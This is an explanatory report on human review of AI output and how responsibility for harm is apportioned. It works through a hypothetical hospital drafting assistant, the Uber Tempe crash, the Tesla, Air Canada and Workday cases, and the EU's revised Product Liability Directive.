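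People are sometimes good at reviewing AI output. The child-welfare workers in Allegheny County often resisted miscalculated scores, and Agarwal and colleagues' participants did better than GPT-4o on the statements the model was unsure about. These examples are evidence against the general claim that human review fails, but they do not justify requiring it everywhere. Review worked under particular conditions in each case, and an agency would need evidence that its own reviewers have those conditions too.

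Gaube and colleagues accept that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, and that some oversight may be humanly impossible, so they define effective oversight as a deliberate activity that makes harm less likely or less severe. Under that definition, a hospital could not call its review effective merely because a clinician signs every note. The definition is only useful if somebody measures the harm, but Article 14 does not require anyone to measure a catch rate. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the Act's technical standards should refer to current research on automation bias, which could help close this gap.

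EDPS also discusses a proposal by Laux called "institutionalised distrust", which assumes that reviewers may be mistaken or biased. Organisations would have to justify using the system, rotate overseers, involve several people in decisions and publish the results of their oversight tests. People affected could challenge the outcome in court. Green wants something similar, so the remaining disagreement is largely about timing. Green would require the evidence before an agency adopts the algorithm, whereas Article 14 lets a provider sell a system that people should be able to oversee and leaves others to find out whether they can.

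Green's order seems right when a wrong decision is hard to reverse, as with a prison sentence. For a drafting assistant, a limited rollout with planted errors could produce the evidence at little risk. The group can tell whether review has become an excuse by asking what the vendor has repaired since the reviewers began reporting errors. If the assistant still misses late results, the group should insist on a repair rather than accept another warning to check carefully.

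## Tracing a failure and apportioning responsibility

Even well-tested review lets some omissions through. When the hospital group's head of patient safety opened an incident on 22 September over the missed follow-ups, the easiest people to blame were the clinicians who had signed the notes. Whether blaming them is fair depends on evidence held by several companies, and some of it will be lost unless someone secures it quickly.

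### The procedure after harm

The group can work through five steps:

1. Contact the affected patients, suspend whatever may be causing harm, and preserve the records.
2. Establish which version, template and settings produced each affected draft.
3. Find out what each party knew at the time and what it could have changed.
4. Compare what each party did with its duties under the law and the ownership table.
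5. Decide separately on repairs, discipline and compensation.

Repairs can destroy evidence. If the vendor restores the old template before anyone copies the new one, investigators may be unable to rerun the affected visits. On the first day, the group should also ask the vendor and the health record supplier to stop automatic deletion, and have the vendor pass the request on to the model company. If a company keeps logs for only six months, its record of a visit on 10 June could be deleted by 10 December.

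Hindsight can distort the third step. By late September everyone knows that the template leaves out follow-ups, but the vendor's head of product should be judged on what she knew on 9 June, when an engineer changed the template, and what she would have learned from a routine test. How much control a person had also matters. A clinician who distrusted the drafts but couldn't switch the assistant off or get more time could do little except report the problem.

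The three decisions in the last step need different amounts of proof. The vendor can lengthen the follow-up field as soon as the short one seems a probable cause. Before disciplining someone, a manager needs to know that the person neglected a duty they could have carried out. Compensation depends on whether a patient was harmed and on what the law requires, and an organisation may owe it even if none of its staff behaved badly. It helps to have different people run these inquiries, because staff will say less about what went wrong if they expect a disciplinary panel to use their answers.

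### Who answers for the missed follow-ups

Suppose the safety office identifies 40 patients, all seen after 9 June. Investigators run each visit through the old and new templates several times and compare the drafts with the notes that clinicians signed. In 28 cases, only the old template reliably includes the follow-up. In nine, both templates leave it out because the result arrived after the assistant had read the record. In the other three, the original draft included the follow-up and the clinician deleted it.

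| Question | Deciding record, and what investigators find | Who answers | If the record is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which template was in use? | Health record system's log of each draft: the shortened one, every time | Vendor's head of product, for releasing it untested | Nobody can reliably separate the 28 cases from the nine |
| Did the group know of the change? | Vendor's release notices: none sent | Vendor's head of product; the group's chief medical information officer had no reason to retest | Assume no notice, since the vendor had the duty to send one |
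| Did the vendor know about late results? | Signed test report: 25% omitted. Instructions: only a general warning | Vendor's head of product | The group has to argue that the vendor should have tested for this |
| Had anyone approved the clinic? | Written approvals: none for the clinics where 14 of the visits took place | Group's chief medical officer | Nobody can show that the use was authorised |
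| Did clinicians have time to check? | Schedules and staff complaints: one minute per draft, and warnings since May | Group's director of primary care | Don't assume that they had time |
| Who removed the follow-up? | Edit history: the clinician, in three visits | The clinician, who may have had a medical reason | The assistant may get the blame for all 40 |
| Did the language model change? | Vendor's nightly test on invented visits: no sudden difference | Nobody at the model company, on this evidence | The model company remains a possible cause |

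The right-hand column mostly follows the principle that a gap in the records should count against whoever had the duty to keep them. It would be unfair to apply this to a party that never had that duty, which is a reason to assign record-keeping before anything goes wrong.

The causes of all 40 cases need to be fixed. The vendor should restore the longer field and make the assistant check for new results before the clinician signs. The group should stop the assistant from running in clinics without approval and give clinicians more time. Fewer people need to be considered for discipline. The director of primary care had months of warnings and the authority to change the schedule, so she has more to explain than a clinician who spent the minute she had reading the draft.

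Compensation concerns only patients who suffered harm. Suppose six did, five of them after the draft left out a follow-up. For those five, it seems reasonable for the vendor to bear about 70% of the cost and the group 30%, because the vendor introduced one fault, knew of another and told nobody, while the group's short schedule greatly reduced the chance of catching either. These percentages are a matter of judgment. If the vendor had sent a notice and the group had ignored it, an equal split would be fairer. The missing approvals probably matter more for discipline than for compensation, because the chief medical officer might well have approved those clinics if asked, and the omissions would have happened anyway. In the sixth case, the clinician deleted the follow-up, so if she was negligent, the group would probably have to pay as her employer.

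### Uber's findings and the driver's conviction

Separate inquiries into the same event can reach very different results, as they did after the 2018 Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, which killed Elaine Herzberg. US investigators used data and video from the car to reconstruct the last seconds before impact. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the car hit her as she pushed a bicycle across the road. It classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist. Each time the label changed, the system ignored her earlier positions, so it never predicted her path correctly.

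The system detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed it to hold off hard braking for one second in case the alarm was false, and then not to brake hard if that could make the crash less severe but not prevent it. Uber relied on the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who was looking down until about a second before impact.

The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. It also found serious failings at Uber:

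- The company had disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking during tests, to avoid possible radar interference.
- It had removed the second employee from each car, less than five months before the crash according to Fortune (2019).
- It could review video of its drivers but rarely did.
- It had not designed the system to expect people crossing away from a crosswalk, although its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times and it trained its drivers for such encounters.

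The video counted against both Vasquez and Uber. It recorded where Vasquez was looking, and Uber could have used such recordings to notice inattentive drivers earlier.

Only Vasquez faced criminal charges. In March 2019, a prosecutor found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber, as Wamsley reports in *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car*. Uber had already settled with Herzberg's family, according to another Fortune report (2019). Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, and in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' supervised probation. WSIU's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that, according to her lawyers, she had been looking at a work messaging program while the television show played on another phone. They also argued that Uber should share the blame.

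The NTSB does not assign fault, and US law bars its accident reports as evidence in civil suits for damages. This separation lets investigators concentrate on preventing the next crash. But a victim's family suing a company cannot show a jury the agency's findings about the company and has to prove them again with other evidence.

### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Madeleine Clare Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that the human operator of an automated system can absorb the blame for a failure in a similar way, protecting the reputation of the technology and its makers. The operator is close to the accident and easy to identify, but may have had little control over how the system behaved. Elish's examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight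 447. Public accounts of both emphasised the operators' mistakes more than the design of the systems they were using.

Vasquez fits this description only in part, because she could control where she looked. The unfairness is more that she was convicted while no one was criminally charged over Uber's decisions, which had made a foreseeable lapse more dangerous. The hospital's clinicians are a clearer example, because they had one minute for each draft and the warning they received did not mention late results.

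Nouis, Uren and Jariwala (2025) spoke to 40 clinicians, developers and administrators at one NHS trust in England for *Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making*. The clinicians felt ultimately liable for what happened to patients, even though they relied on AI output they often could not explain.

Experiments on blame partly support Elish. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, asked people to judge hypothetical crashes in cars where a human and a machine shared control. When only one made a mistake, participants blamed that one more. When both made mistakes, they blamed the human more than the machine. Failures that remain after human review are likely to be shared in this way, because a reviewer has usually missed any error that causes harm.

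Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, gave each of 2,000 US adults one of four cases in which a doctor's treatment decision harmed a patient. Participants judged doctors who accepted an AI's advice to give standard care more favorably than those who rejected it. Doctors who rejected AI advice to depart from standard care gained no similar advantage.

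A record of the AI's advice can also make a doctor more likely to be held liable. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) asked people to act as jurors in a case about a brain bleed that a radiologist had missed. About 73% sided with the patient if the AI had flagged the bleed, compared with 50% if the AI had missed it too. Participants were more lenient when they also learned how often the AI raised false alarms.

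Hospitals that log every AI warning may therefore be creating evidence against their own radiologists, which gives them a reason to keep fewer records. Also recording the false alarm rate gives jurors a fairer picture, because a radiologist who dismisses a type of warning that is usually wrong may be acting sensibly. All three experiments used short written cases, but real jurors hear more evidence and discuss it with each other.

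### The crash data in Benavides v. Tesla

A Florida jury placed only part of the blame for a fatal crash on the driver. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo with its Autopilot driver assistance switched on. He bent down to look for his phone, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked vehicle. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that the crash killed Naibel Benavides, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend.

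Tesla told the plaintiffs that it could not find key data about the crash. The plaintiffs hired a hacker known for recovering data from damaged Teslas. Within minutes of examining a copy of the car's Autopilot unit, he found the data marked for deletion, along with confirmation that Tesla had received it, according to a Washington Post investigation quoted by FlowingData (2025). Tesla's lawyer told jurors that the company would never have thought to hide the data, because it proved that an attentive driver would have had time to react. "We didn't think we had it, and we found out we did," he said, as The Spokesman-Review reports.

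In August 2025, the jury found the driver mostly to blame (Fortune, 2025) and assigned 33% of the fault to Tesla. iFeng's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026) reports that Tesla owes about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. The judge upheld the verdict in February 2026.

Tesla's appeal is pending before the Eleventh Circuit, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which filed a brief in July supporting Tesla. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also asked the court to overturn the verdict, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. Applied to Tesla's $43 million share of the compensatory damages, that limit would be about $129 million.

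It's impossible to tell from a verdict how much the data influenced jurors. But if Tesla's account was right, the company had evidence that helped its case and lost much of the benefit by not producing it first. The hospital's vendor could make the same mistake with logs showing that a draft had included the follow-up.

### A chatbot's promise and a vendor's hiring tool

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided in February 2024, the airline argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told a customer. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, the chatbot told him that he could buy a ticket and claim the reduced bereavement fare afterwards. The answer linked to a page that said the opposite, and Air Canada refused the refund.

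A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument, because the chatbot was part of the airline's website and the airline was responsible for everything on it. It also held that Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the site against another. It awarded him C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. Moffatt had kept a screenshot of the conversation. Air Canada gave no information about how the chatbot worked, and relied on contract terms without providing the relevant ones.

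The tribunal did not need to ask who had built the chatbot. Its reasoning supports making the hospital group the one organisation that answers to patients, although the decision does not bind other courts.

*Mobley v. Workday* raises the reverse question, whether a vendor can be held responsible for its customers' decisions. Derek Mobley and other job applicants allege that Workday's screening software discriminated against them when they applied to employers that used it. Federal discrimination law covers an employer's agents as well as the employer. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin reasoned that employers cannot escape liability by delegating "traditional functions, like hiring, to a third party" (quoted in JD Supra's *OFCCP Week In Review*, 2024). According to Akin, she let the case proceed because it was plausible that customers had delegated rejecting and advancing candidates to Workday.

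The applicants have since won several procedural rulings. In May 2025, the judge gave preliminary approval for people with similar age claims to join the case. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* notes that Workday could contest this after both sides had gathered evidence. In March 2026, she held that applicants can challenge practices that disadvantage older people without showing intent. HR Dive reports that two federal appeals courts disagree on this point. In July, she refused Workday an immediate appeal, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

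A June 2026 ruling on California law went further in separating the vendor's responsibility from the customer's. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood) explains that a vendor acting as an employer's agent is directly liable for its own part in regulated activities such as hiring, whether or not the employer is liable.

No court has yet found that Workday's software discriminated against anyone. On 10 November 2026, the company asked the judge to reject the proposed classes and break up the age-discrimination group, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Workday says it is a software vendor and made none of the hiring decisions, because each customer switches on and configures the features. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that the hearing is set for 9 March 2027.

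Much of the dispute now concerns records. To belong to the age group, a person must show that Workday's AI features scored, sorted, ranked or screened them. Workday argues that there is "no evidence" of this for most members, and that the data the applicants obtained does not include age. A gap in the records helps Workday, because the applicants have to prove their case. US courts can penalise a party that destroys evidence it had a duty to keep, but that is of little use if nobody had to create the record.

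### The EU's new rules on defective products

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) deals with this problem more directly. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person does not have to prove that anyone was careless. She has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. The directive also makes each of these easier to prove in some circumstances:

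| Rule | When it applies | Effect on record-keeping |
|---|---|---|
| Court-ordered disclosure | The claimant has made her claim plausible | The company must find relevant evidence and may have to present it in an understandable form |
| Defect presumed after non-disclosure | The company fails to disclose relevant evidence it has | Punishes withholding records, but not necessarily failing to create them |
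| Defect presumed after a breach of safety law | The product broke a mandatory rule meant to prevent that kind of harm | May punish missing logs that the law required |
| Defect, causation or both presumed because of complexity | Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and the claimant shows that the defect or causal link is likely | Good records help the company to rebut the presumption |
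| Joint liability | Several companies are liable for the same damage | Each may have to pay the whole sum, and records help the payer to recover from the others |

Suppose a patient of the hospital group is harmed by an assistant sold after the new rules take effect. She could sue the vendor as the manufacturer, and perhaps the model company as the maker of a defective component. If the vendor refused to hand over the template history, the court would presume that the assistant was defective. If the vendor had never kept one, that presumption might not help her, but the missing history would make her case harder to prove, which would strengthen her argument for the presumption based on complexity. Courts have yet to decide how these rules interact.

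The vendor could not reduce the patient's compensation by pointing out that a clinician had also missed the omission, because the directive does not allow a reduction for a third party's contribution. This spares the patient an argument over how responsibility is divided and limits how much blame the vendor can shift to the clinician. The vendor may still try to recover money from the group under national law.

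The directive's time limits justify keeping records for much longer than the AI Act's six months. A claimant generally has three years to sue from when she learns of the damage, the defect and the company responsible. Her right to claim ends ten years after the company put the product on the market, or 25 years if an injury was slow to appear. A vendor that deletes its logs after six months could face a claim nine years later and have no logs to rebut a presumption.

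The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property unless the property is used solely for work, and the loss or corruption of data that isn't used for work at all. It wouldn't help a rejected job applicant or Moffatt, because their losses were of other kinds. It also doesn't normally apply to the hospital group, which supplies medical care and did not make the assistant. The group could count as a manufacturer if it substantially modified the assistant and put the changed version into service.

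The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 for claims based on fault, including claims against organisations that use AI. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A patient who blames the hospital group's schedule or its unapproved rollout therefore depends on national law, and may find it easier to get evidence from the vendor than from the group.

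### When contracts and insurance change the division

Under the directive, companies cannot use a contract to escape liability to an injured person, but they can largely decide how to divide the cost between themselves. Many software contracts limit what the vendor pays. Suppose the hospital group and its vendor owe injured patients €2 million and the evidence supports the 70:30 split, so the vendor's share is €1.4 million. Suppose also that their contract caps the vendor's liability at €300,000, and nobody compared that cap with the ownership table. If the cap is valid, the group pays €1.7 million, or 85% of the total instead of 30%.

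The group can avoid this by excluding personal injury from the cap or setting the cap high enough to cover the vendor's duties, though it may have to accept less from a small vendor. The directive allows a manufacturer to waive its right to recover from a small company that supplied defective software. A manufacturer that waives this right takes on the cost of the supplier's mistakes and should test the component accordingly.

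Contracts have less effect on people who didn't sign them. If Workday's customers had all agreed to take responsibility for hiring decisions, that might help Workday recover its costs from them, but the agreement alone would not prevent applicants from suing Workday. A contract can still help establish what happened if it requires each company to preserve records and share them after an incident. Without such a clause, the group might have to sue its own supplier to find out whether it has a claim.

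Insurance determines whether a party that owes money can pay it. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several US insurers had sought regulators' permission to exclude AI-related claims from business policies, and standard exclusions for generative AI became available to US insurers in January 2026. If the vendor's policy contains one, the group may recover little of the vendor's 70% share. The group should ask to see the policy wording as well as the certificate, and check its own policy for the same exclusion.

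Insurers can also encourage good records by asking for logs and test results before they offer cover or pay a claim. But liability policies often forbid the insured to admit fault without the insurer's consent, which may discourage a hospital from explaining to a patient what happened. The group should agree with its insurer in advance that staff may give patients a factual account. Otherwise it may compensate a patient without telling her why nobody followed up her test.
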